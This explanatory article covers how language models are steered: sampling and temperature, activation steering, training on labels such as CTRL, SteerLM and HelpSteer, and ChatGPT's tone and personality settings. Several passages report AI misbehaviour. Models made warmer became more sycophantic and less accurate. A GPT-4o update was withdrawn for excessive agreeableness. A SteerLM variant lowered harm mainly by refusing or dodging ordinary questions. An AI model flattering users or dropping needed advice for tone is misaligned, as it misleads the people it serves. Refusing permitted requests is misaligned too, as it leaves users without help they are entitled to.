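# Steering language models with labels, examples and simple controls: whether users can aim them and how to measure it

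## What it means to steer a language model

Steerability is how well a person with a particular goal can get a language model to produce output that meets it. A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions. Users often want an answer that is not only good but also shorter, friendlier or readable by a twelve-year-old. A control is anything they can set or supply to get such an answer, from a typed instruction to a switch in a menu.

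Researchers define steerability in slightly different ways. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, start from one user with one specific goal, while *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) starts from the range of goals that users might state. A review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), treats steerability as a matter of degree along one dimension, such as a preference or a norm. The difference matters in practice because a control that makes every answer much warmer does well under the review's definition but poorly serves a user who wanted only slightly more warmth.

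Suppose someone asks a chatbot for interview advice, gets a decent but brisk reply, and asks for a warmer version that isn't any longer. This request raises four questions that are easy to confuse.

Producibility is whether the model can produce a warm answer of that length at all, and here it surely can. Vafa and colleagues distinguish this from steerability because a model may be able to generate the text a user wants even if the user never finds the words to get it.

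A control meant to make an answer warmer should make it warmer by as much as the user wants. The target is the output the user wants, or the set of attribute values that output should have. A control can fall short of the target or overshoot it. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) calls both errors miscalibration.

A side effect is a change in something the user did not ask to change, such as length. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write more warmly, the average answer was shorter, at 734 characters against 877. This would satisfy a user who asked for warmer text that was no longer than before, but about a sixth of the text is gone, and the lost part may have contained the advice.

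Correctness is whether the content is true or solves the task, whatever its style. Suppose the brisk version included a warning that arriving twenty minutes late would probably ruin the application, and the warm version replaced it with reassurance that interviewers understand lateness. The control would have made the advice warmer, as intended, but worse for the reader.

### How a model generates text

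Any control over a language model works by changing the words it produces. Models produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes generating a reply as a loop. The software assembles the prompt (all the text supplied so far), splits it into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through the layers of a neural network, whose parameters, or weights, were fixed during training. The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

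Jurafsky and Martin work this through with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network produces raw scores, known as logits: 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that*. A function named softmax turns the scores *u* into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(u of that word) / sum of exp(u) over all words

This gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Always taking the top word produces generic, repetitive text, so most systems draw the next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of *all* rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Temperature controls only variety. It never changes which word ranks first, and it can't be aimed at a quality such as warmth or formality. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different answers,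 so a single reply isn't enough to judge a control.

The same four words show why side effects are hard to avoid. Suppose a control adds 1 to the score of *your*, on the theory that friendly text addresses the reader more. The probability of *your* rises from 0.15 to 0.32. Because the probabilities must sum to one, *all* drops from 0.44 to 0.35 and *the* from 0.33 to 0.26, though the control wasn't meant to make either less likely. And since each chosen token becomes part of the text for the next step, a small change in probabilities early on can lead to a very different answer.

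Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey, write the general case like this:

P(X | C) = p(x₁ | C) × p(x₂ | x₁, C) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, C) × …

The probability of a text X given a control condition C is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given C and the tokens before it. Without C, the formula describes ordinary generation. The practical question is how to supply C to the model.

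### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. In an early example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old generated a similar request about gravity. Developers address this with instruction tuning, in which they continue the training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a suitable response. A later stage uses rankings of alternative responses to make the preferred kind more likely. Fine-tuning means continuing to train any existing model on new data, which changes its weights.

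The company that runs a product can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before everything the user types. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long and included an instruction to use a natural, warm and empathetic tone in emotional or advice-driven conversations. A user who asks for more warmth in those conversations is therefore adjusting a tone the company has already chosen.

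According to *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, the later stages of training also push models towards the style of one generic, educated, accommodating assistant, and models often keep that style even when it conflicts with what the user wants. This may be why a control has a weak effect, in which case rewording the menu will not fix it.

### Four places where a control can act

IBM's software toolkit *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts controls by the part of the process they change.

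Developers can apply a control during training. They might fine-tune the model on thousands of warm answers, or tag the training texts so that a user can later request one kind of text by its tag. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) judge full fine-tuning to be reliable on its target task. They also find that it is expensive, needs a lot of data, is prone to changing behaviour that nobody targeted, and is hard to undo.

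One way to steer a language model is to change its prompt. The user types "be warmer" or pastes in two letters whose tone they like, or the product adds a sentence on their behalf. This takes almost no effort and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the results depend on the phrasing, and on the order of any examples, in ways that are hard to predict.

Software can also alter the token probabilities just before it draws a token, as in the *your* calculation above, without changing the prompt or the network. It can rule out some tokens, or generate several continuations and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* adjusts how strongly a system prompt affects the reply by using contrastive decoding, which compares the token scores under two conditions and exaggerates the difference.

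Activation steering works further inside. Activations are the numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, on the way to its scores. In one common recipe, contrastive activation addition, researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest, record the activations at one layer for both texts in each pair, and average the differences. That average is a list of numbers, a vector *v*, which points (say) from cold to warm. During the reply the software adds it to the activations *h* of that layer:

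h′ = h + strength × v

A strength of zero leaves the model unchanged, and a negative strength pushes it in the opposite direction. Miehling and colleagues used a strength of −10 at layer 15 of a Llama 2 model to make it less likely to agree with whatever the user had just said. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed commercial chatbots do not have.

Past a certain point, increasing the strength of steering can reduce its effect. Miehling and colleagues tested a related method on a small model, increasing the weight the network gives to chosen words of the prompt, at strengths from 5 to 30. Beyond roughly 10 to 15, the quality of the answers fell, as did compliance with the instructions, which the method was supposed to improve. The best value will probably differ from model to model, but a slider built on this method would have to stop well short of the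 maximum strength.

### What the user sees

The user sees only a label, a setting, an example, a slider or a text box, not the mechanism behind it.

A label is a tag or score that developers attach to training texts and that a user can later supply to request text of that kind. A setting is a fixed choice in a product, such as more, default or less warmth. A slider has graded positions that set the strength of one attribute. An example is a sample of the wanted output, placed in the prompt; textbooks call it a demonstration. Examples seem to convey mainly the task and the format. Jurafsky and Martin note that even demonstrations with wrong answers can improve results. Examples can therefore help a user who wants to borrow a tone, but users shouldn't expect correct examples to make the answers correct.

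A control's appearance on screen does not show where it acts on the model. A warmth slider might replace a sentence in the system prompt or scale a vector at layer 15, and it would look the same to the user. A label depends on both training and the prompt, because developers must train the model with the label before a user can put it in a prompt. Anyone judging a control therefore has to examine the model's output.

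### Steerability and correctness

The best-known tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring. MMLU, a common one, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including medicine and law, and the score is the share of right answers. A test like this cannot show steerability because every user wants the same answer to a given question, so it doesn't measure whether the model can serve users with different goals.

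Right-or-wrong scoring is also too coarse, because it gives zero both to an answer that is slightly too warm and to one that is three times too long. Chang and colleagues instead measure steering error, the distance between the requested attribute values and those of the output, across several attributes at once. They also object that benchmarks drawn from real chats lean towards common requests. Users often want text that is more formal and longer, but rarely text that is more formal and shorter. Requests for warmer text without added length also seem rare.

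An answer can also meet every requirement about its form and be entirely false. Some tests check whether an answer contains no commas, includes a given keyword, or runs to more than thirty sentences, all of which a program can verify without evaluating the content.

Liang and colleagues treat control over expression as a separate axis from knowledge and reasoning. This is right as a definition, and it is why the two need separate scores, but in practice changing how a model expresses itself can also change its accuracy. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues made warmer gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average, on tasks that included trivia and medical questions. Four of the five still performed about as well as before on MMLU and a mathematics benchmark, so a developer who checked correctness with only those two tests would have missed the problem in those four.

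*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable gap in agents, which are models that call other programs to carry out tasks. The agent had to decide whether to use a tool, request missing information or decline. On this first decision, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 42.0% with one form of activation steering and 40.5% with a written prompt. On the follow-up, it scored 16.25% with steering and 24.5% with the prompt, so a test that stopped after the first turn would have favoured the worse control.

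Warmth can't be checked against a correct answer, so a person or a model has to rate it. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers now often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs one at a time or in pairs. The judge can make mistakes, such as rating an answer as warm because it is long, so its scores need checking against human ratings on at least a sample. Chang and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by choosing attributes that a formula can compute, such as word count and reading difficulty, but this excludes warmth.

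### The order of work

For someone who has to offer users a control, or judge one, the work goes roughly in this order.

1. Choose a control, and test a plain written instruction beside it. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, prompting beat every steering method on instruction following and follow-up success in all three models, so a more elaborate control has to earn its place.
2. State the target, including what should stay put. For the interview advice that could mean two points more on a seven-point warmth rating, with the length within a tenth of the original.
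3. Measure movement and side effects against answers generated without the control, over many requests and several draws of each.
4. Check correctness with the control switched on, using open-ended questions that have known answers as well as multiple choice.
5. Give the control to people who have a goal and did not build it, and see whether they get there.
6. Report movement, side effects and correctness separately before combining them into any single score, along with the model version, the strengths tried and the judge.

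## Labels built into training

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) made an early large-scale attempt to train a model on labels. Their model had 1.63 billion parameters and learned from 140 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, old books, Amazon reviews, news sites and Reddit forums. They began each stretch of text with a control code naming its source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. They trained the model in the usual way, with the code as the condition C in the formula from Liang and colleagues' survey.

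These codes came with the text, such as a review's star rating or a web page's address, so nobody had to write them by hand. After training, a user types a code and the model continues with text of that kind. The model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider when given the Horror code followed by "A knife". With the Reviews code and the same words, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" and a rating of 4.0.

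Users can request only what the developers labelled. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) compared another method with CTRL on seven topics and found that CTRL's roughly 50 codes matched five of them, with none for military or space.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why training makes a model use a label at all. Suppose the training text mixes Wikipedia and Reddit, with no codes. The model then has to guess the source as it goes:

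p(next token | text so far) = sum over sources of p(next token | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

After a few chatty sentences, a language model assigns a higher probability to Reddit as the source and continues in that style. A code states the source directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it. The code improves predictions only to the extent that it adds information to the text so far, and if it adds none, training doesn't teach the model to use it. For example, a humour score is informative before the first word of a reply but much less so after two jokes. Castillo and colleagues therefore splice unrelated passages together in their training data, so that the earlier text reveals less about what follows and the labels matter more.

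### Training on scores

CTRL's codes mostly name a kind of text, but someone who wants a slightly funnier answer needs a graded label. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2023) used scores for attributes such as humour and toxicity. The method has four steps.

They first trained a model to predict the scores. They used Open Assistant, a public set of 48,800 conversations in which people had rated each reply, and kept seven of its 13 attributes. They converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9 and wrote the numbers out as text, as in `quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9`. The predictor reads a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and learns to generate the scores *v*. Training lowers this quantity, the loss:

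loss = −sum over t of log P(vₜ | x, y, earlier scores)

Next, the predictor scored all the replies, including those in a second dataset of 348,600 conversations that had no such ratings. Its scores also replaced the human ratings in Open Assistant, because some raters are stricter than others and a single predictor is more consistent. This change alone raised the finished model's quality from 98.1% to 102.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's, as judged by GPT-4.

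The third step produces the model that people use. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the same replies, with the scores placed between prompt and reply:

loss = −sum over t of log P(yₜ | v, x, earlier tokens of y)

This is the first formula with the scores and the reply swapped. The model can learn from bad replies without imitating them by default, because the scores mark which replies are bad.

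In the optional last step, the new model answers the training prompts with quality set to 9, and the predictor scores the answers. The developers then fine-tune the model again on these answers, each labeled with the predictor's score rather than the requested 9. This step added only half a percentage point.

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) skipped that step and collected ratings from 0 to 4 for attributes closer to everyday needs. Correctness covers both errors and omissions. Complexity runs from language a child could follow to the language of an expert, and verbosity from terse to long-winded. The table shows one of the paper's rated examples in the format of the third step, beside a request a user might make. It omits the labels carried over from Open Assistant.

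| | Training record | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A passage on blue light, to summarise in two sentences | What is gravity? |
| Scores | `helpfulness:4, correctness:4, coherence:4, complexity:2, verbosity:2` | `helpfulness:4, correctness:4, coherence:4, complexity:0, verbosity:1` |
| Reply | "Blue light is a type of light with a short wavelength…" | The model generates this |

A second reply to the blue-light prompt only copied the first sentence of the passage. It scored 0 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, but 4 for coherence.

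### How far the output moved

Dong and colleagues tested the toxicity label on 100 prompts that people had written to provoke bad answers. Google's Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the replies from 0 to 1.

| Toxicity label | Average measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

Average toxicity rises with the label, but the range is narrow, and more than half of the increase comes between 0 and 3. Even at the maximum label, the average is far below 0.5, a common cut-off for calling a text toxic. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) calls SteerLM's calibration excellent, which seems generous given these figures.

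The humour test used two prompts and no measurements. Asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. Asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low settings, added a quip about brushing one's teeth at 6, and at 9 answered "By spending it with you, of course!" For the first prompt, the setting seemed to turn jokes on or off rather than adjust the amount of humour, with the side effect that a user who wanted a mild joke got none at low settings.

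The verbosity label worked better. When Wang and colleagues raised it, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity label moved the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 in US school grades, though the label is supposed to range from text for children to text for experts. The reading-level formula uses only word and sentence length, so it may miss some of the change. In the gravity example, only the complex answer mentioned the curvature of spacetime. Wang and colleagues reported only the matching measure for each label, so it is unclear whether the longer answers were also harder to read or less accurate.

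### Quality against preference training

Most of the testing measured quality. In the rival method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to earn higher rewards, which leaves the user with no score to change afterwards. According to NVIDIA's training guide, RLHF reinforces good behaviour directly, while SteerLM sorts possible replies into labelled categories.

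On 80 varied questions scored by GPT-4, SteerLM reached 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total and an RLHF-trained LLaMA model reached 94.2%. The gap is hard to interpret because SteerLM had 43 billion parameters and the LLaMA model had 30 billion. SteerLM's answers were also longer, averaging 1,906 characters against 1,219, and GPT-4 is known to favour long answers. Dong and colleagues also tested their own method with parts removed, which is more informative. Fine-tuning on Open Assistant without scores gave 79.7%, and adding the human scores gave 96.2%.

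Wang and colleagues started both methods from the same model, Llama 2 70B. SteerLM scored 7.54 and RLHF 7.21 on MT Bench, a set of two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of ten. Human raters preferred SteerLM's answer in 62.9% of comparisons. SteerLM used 1,536 hours of processor time, while RLHF used 7,168. However, the two models had different training data, so the labels may not fully explain SteerLM's advantage.

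### Why a label is not a guarantee

The third step trains the model to reproduce existing replies given their scores. It doesn't check whether a new answer matches the scores the user asked for. If the training scores are noisy, or if the prompt already determines how a reply should sound, the model can predict the replies well while mostly ignoring the scores.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, acknowledge this problem and propose SteerLM 2.0. They begin by working out how often an ideal model would give each reply. By Bayes' rule,

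P(reply | scores, prompt) ∝ P(scores | prompt, reply) × P(reply | prompt)

The first factor on the right comes from the score predictor, and the second from an ordinary fine-tuned model without labels. Suppose a prompt has three replies, short, medium and long, and the ordinary model generates them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The user asks for a verbosity of 1, and the predictor gives the replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05 of having that score. The products are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.015, and dividing by their sum gives 0.51, 0.43 and 0.06. The short reply rises from 20% to 51%, but even this ideal model would still give the medium one 43% of the time, because the probabilities depend on both the request and what is usual for the prompt.

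The next task is to train a real model, Q, towards the ideal, P. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over replies of P(reply) × log(P(reply) / Q(reply))

This sum can't be computed over every possible reply, so Wang and colleagues had the original SteerLM model generate ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts. They weighted each reply by the product in Bayes' rule, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, and scaled the weights to sum to one. Training then makes a reply more likely if its weight is above the share the current model gives it, and less likely if it is below. In the example, suppose the original model generated the short, medium and long replies with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and each came up once. Each reply starts with a share of a third, so training makes the short reply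 (weight 0.57) more likely and the long one (0.07) less likely, and hardly changes the medium one (0.36).

This should make labels more reliable, but the published results don't test whether, for example, someone who asks for a verbosity of 1 now gets it more often. Wang and colleagues wanted good answers, so they sampled replies with only one set of scores: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity.

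The quality comparison was on fairly equal terms, since every method started from Llama 3 70B and the labelled and preference-trained models used ratings from the same dataset. PPO is a standard form of RLHF, and DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

| Method | MT Bench | TruthfulQA (facts) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (simple requests) | Arena Hard (mostly coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
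| Fine-tuning without scores | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| DPO, repeated | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 came first on MT Bench. On the other three tests it scored below plain fine-tuning on the same conversations, though the gap on Arena Hard is well within the margin of error. Labels seem to do little harm to quality, but quality isn't a strong reason to choose them.

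### Numbers or words

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala et al., 2024) reports the worst published result for SteerLM. The paper's own method also trains on labels, but writes them as phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful". For comparison, the researchers built a SteerLM version that used `harmful:0,helpful:2` instead. This version became less harmful mainly by becoming less helpful, refusing questions or answering different ones. For example, when asked for a shampoo prank to play on a sister, it replied that the sister was not a living person.

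Its perplexity also became very large. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. A value of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Here the measuring model was the one training started from, so the text had drifted far from what that model would be likely to write.

This reimplementation differed from the original in ways that could well cause drift. Dong and colleagues trained mainly on existing replies, with at most one round on the model's own output. Abadal Lloret and colleagues ran 20 rounds of sampling and retraining on a model of only 2.8 billion parameters, and used GPT-3.5 instead of a trained predictor to assign the labels. High perplexity also isn't always a fault, since the replies people preferred in the same dataset scored about 190, too high to fit on the chart. In the HelpSteer tests, which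 used a different model to measure perplexity, SteerLM's answers had the lowest perplexity of the methods compared, at 2.9 against 8.2 for plain fine-tuning.

The comparison between numbers and words is more useful, because both versions had the same labeller and much the same training. Words worked better. They also worked better than arbitrary tokens for marking five levels of toxicity. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the tokens with phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", the average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.148 to 0.082, probably because the model had already learned what "nontoxic" means. Free-form comments from GPT-3.5 brought no improvement, perhaps because they sometimes contradicted each other.

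Castillo and colleagues found much the same in 2026. They fine-tuned one small model on a set of steered conversations in two ways, with either a plain instruction in the prompt or a SteerLM-style list of labels and levels. Across 100 concepts, the instruction steered more strongly. They note that the set-up favoured the instruction, and the test rewarded a strong presence of the concept, so it can't settle which method is better when a user wants only a little of the concept.

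### Labels that move together

Labels are separate on the menu but often not in the data. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two scores rise and fall in perfect step. These are the correlations of each label with helpfulness in NVIDIA's two datasets:

| Label | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
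| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

If raters tend to find long answers helpful, a model trained on their scores will give longer answers when a user asks only for more helpful ones. That risk is much smaller in the second dataset. But with a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, the training data contains very few replies that are helpful but wrong, or correct but unhelpful, so the model can hardly learn to treat the two labels as separate controls.

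Leaving labels out of training also shows that a label can affect attributes other than the one it names. When Wang and colleagues dropped verbosity from the HelpSteer labels, answers became shorter, as expected, but the factual accuracy score also fell, from 0.561 to 0.522. Dropping helpfulness raised it to 0.575. Without the correctness label, the answers read as slightly more advanced and scored lower on MT Bench.

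Unusual combinations of labels are the hardest for a model to follow. Very few training replies are both highly complex and very terse, so a model asked for that combination has to extrapolate. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem in their last step by sampling only combinations that already occurred in the data. CTRL sometimes managed new mixtures. Combining its code for a diet forum with its code for translation produced text that stayed coherent over several lines, which the translation code alone did not do. The forum posts had several lines and the translation examples only one, so the forum code affected the layout as well as the topic. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* observes that methods built to control one attribute rarely extend to two.

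The meaning of a score also depends on the dataset. In HelpSteer, the default for complexity and verbosity was 4. Replies in HelpSteer2 were about three times as long, and a default of 2 gave better answers. A product that kept the same scores after retraining on a new dataset would therefore behave differently, even if its menu stayed the same.

### Labels in 2026, and what they cost

Research on label conditioning continues, but much of the recent work has moved to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Castillo and colleagues describe projects from 2025 and 2026 that label this text with web addresses, other source information or harmfulness tags. Their own 3-billion-parameter model uses 844 labels, which software derives from another model's internal features and attaches to each short stretch of text. They wanted many labels because a team that picks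 a few by hand must restart training if it later needs another. The labels steered their model about as strongly as written prompts steered two better-trained models of similar size, but their model's answers were worse overall.

Labelling is the main expense. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 people rated replies, with more than three raters for each, and the team discarded roughly half of the ratings. Final agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity. This is a problem because users most want to adjust style, and a model can't learn a finer scale than its raters share. Software labels cost less per item, but Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling a full pretraining set, without repeating any text, would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*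 (2026) adds that a trained control stays tied to the model that learned it, so replacing the model means training the control again.

Labels suit a team that trains its own model, knows in advance which few attributes its users will adjust, and has enough rated examples at every level, including the unpopular levels. A team that rents a closed model can't add labels. If a plain instruction already changes the output enough, labels are probably not worth the money.

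Some attributes should not have a label. If a game studio can raise a toxicity score for a villain's dialogue, anyone else can raise it too, and Dong and colleagues suggest limiting which scores each user may change. If the limit should be the same for everyone, developers can build it into training. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, do this for toxicity. They penalise the model during fine-tuning for straying from outputs that meet a fixed rule, so users have no toxicity setting to change.

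## Ready-made settings in chatbots

As of December 2026, ChatGPT's Personalization menu has four settings that OpenAI calls characteristics: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Each can be set to More, Default or Less. A separate menu, Base style and tone, offers Default and six personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list no change to either menu in October or November 2026.

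In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a help page, the positions have these meanings:

| Characteristic | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | More sincere, kind and friendly | More neutral, with the same length and completeness |
| Enthusiasm | More excitement, curiosity and interest | Calmer and more objective, with the same length and completeness |
| Headers and lists | More headers, lists and tables where they help | More paragraphs |
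| Emoji | Slightly more | A few in chatty replies, none in informational ones |

OpenAI's promise about length applies only when users choose less warmth or less enthusiasm. Someone who wants warmer interview advice that isn't any longer would choose More, which the promise doesn't cover. None of the four settings directly controls length. The closest option is the Efficient personality, which also makes the tone plainer.

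The two menus allow 567 combinations (seven base styles and four settings with three positions each). Testing them all on 100 requests would take 56,700 answers, even with one answer per combination for each request, so a tester has to pick the combinations that matter.

### Complaints about tone

OpenAI added these settings after a year of complaints that ChatGPT was either too agreeable or too cold. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because its replies were overly agreeable. In August it released GPT-5, which users found too reserved and professional. Within eight days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and made GPT-5 warmer.

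GPT-5 came with four optional personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. The current presets mostly date from 12 November 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. Two other current presets, Friendly and Efficient, closely resemble the earlier Listener and Robot. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, argued in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that one default can't meet everyone's needs. The Independent reported that OpenAI told users the presets reflected how people already steered the model.

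OpenAI was also testing controls for how concise, warm or easy to scan the replies were. It released the four characteristics on 19 December, but none of them controlled conciseness. GPT-5.2 had come out eight days earlier, and some users were already complaining about its tone, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that fitting tone and memory to each person can create false intimacy. A month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that 0.15% of users sent messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A warmth setting raises this concern more than a single request does, because it stays on in every chat.

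Default, the middle position between More and Less, has changed since the launch. In January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt to make the default more conversational. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May the company introduced a new default model with fewer gratuitous emoji. Three weeks later OpenAI cut back on long and bullet-heavy replies. Users who had left everything on Default got all these changes. More and Less may have changed too, if they work relative to Default.

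### What else shapes the reply

The characteristics probably work as an extension of custom instructions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*. Custom instructions are standing requests that a user types into the settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states that they are available on every plan and apply immediately to all chats. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on most paid plans, which leaves more room for an old request that contradicts a new setting.

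ChatGPT also uses memories, which are details it keeps from earlier chats. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a version that updates these memories automatically. A user who asked for gentle feedback during a bad week could therefore still get it months later.

OpenAI says that a conflicting memory, or instructions in a conversation, may override or weaken the chosen personality. It doesn't explain in its help pages whether a personality or a characteristic takes priority when the two conflict.

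Such conflicts are easy to create. The consumer guide *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) recommends the Candid personality with all four characteristics set to Less. But OpenAI describes Candid as "direct and encouraging", and one of its sample replies ends with "You've got this." The help page's example of *more* warmth opens with the same words. Someone who wants no encouragement might do better with Efficient.

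In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer tried several combinations of settings, telling ChatGPT each time that Christmas was a few days away. With the friendly, warm and enthusiastic settings, the reply had 82 words and a Christmas tree emoji. With Professional and less warmth and enthusiasm, it had 88 words and still reassured a disorganised reader that they were "in very good company". The reviewer concluded that the settings worked as described. But the reviewer changed the base style and two characteristics together and reported only one reply for each combination, so the test can't show which setting had which effect.

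The personality also doesn't apply to everything ChatGPT writes. OpenAI says the style of emails, résumés, social media posts and code follows the request and its context. A user with the Friendly personality would get chatty interview advice, but would still have to ask for a friendly thank-you note to the interviewer.

### Testing OpenAI's claims

OpenAI says that the settings change only how ChatGPT communicates. That covers several separate claims, each of which needs its own test.

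| Claim | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Capabilities stay the same | Share of correct answers to the same questions under More, Default and Less |
| Less warmth keeps the length | Word counts for the same requests under Default and Less |
| Less warmth keeps answers complete | Share of the points in the Default answers that also appear under Less |
| A personality doesn't change the safety rules | Refusal rates for the same requests under each personality |
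| Drafts and code follow the request, not the personality | Blind comparison of drafts written under Friendly and Efficient |

The help pages give no figures for any of these. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer and reported no increase in sycophancy, or excessive flattery, on its internal tests. That result was for an older model's default personality, not the warmth setting, and it didn't cover accuracy. Komando also tells readers that the settings don't affect accuracy, but offers no test. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models they trained to be warm made more mistakes, though a menu setting may not have the same effect as retraining.

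OpenAI's examples show why length and completeness need separate checks. Its help page gives two answers to a request for interview tips, one warmer than the other, and both have 26 words. The less warm answer covers company research, common questions, relevant examples, questions to ask and logistics. The warmer one begins with ten words of encouragement and leaves out the research and logistics. The two enthusiasm examples have 31 words each, and the more enthusiastic one leaves out practice and logistics. These illustrations may not be typical replies, but checking their length alone would not reveal the missing advice.

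The sample replies for the personalities also differ in content. When a user asks for quick advice before a presentation, the Default reply recommends a slow breath and eye contact, while the Efficient reply recommends repeating a single core message. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered text, the Professional reply is that they probably are, while the Efficient reply is that there isn't enough data to conclude anything.

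The Quirky reply about ants that farm fungi adds that they were already farming when dinosaurs were alive. This is doubtful, since ants seem to have started farming at about the time the dinosaurs died out. Some of these differences between replies may be due to chance, because OpenAI shows only one reply for each personality. Even so, changing the personality may also change the advice.

### A preset that affected everyone

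A preset can also change replies for people who never chose it. Nerdy, a preset from 2025, combined a system prompt for playful language with a reward for that style during training. OpenAI found that the reward also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

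OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. But during training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in replies with and without that prompt. OpenAI says the habit spread further because some of the model's replies later became training examples. The company removed Nerdy in March 2026 and moved the preset's users to Default. GPT-5.5 never had the preset, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

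A few extra mentions of goblins do little harm, but the same process could spread a more serious habit. Comparing replies with the preset on and off would have missed part of this side effect, because the mentions were becoming more common in both. A developer also needs to compare the new model's replies with an older model's.

The 2.5% figure gives some idea of how much people used one preset, but it counts responses, not users, and doesn't cover the four characteristics. Komando's impression that hardly anyone has touched those is anecdotal.

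### Checking that a setting works

Users can easily miss that a setting has no effect, because ChatGPT still gives a fluent reply and the menu still shows the chosen position. Komando suggests running the same prompt before and after changing the settings. The prompt asks for a draft's three weakest points and no praise. This is a poor test because the prompt already asks for bluntness, so the replies may be much the same even if the settings work.

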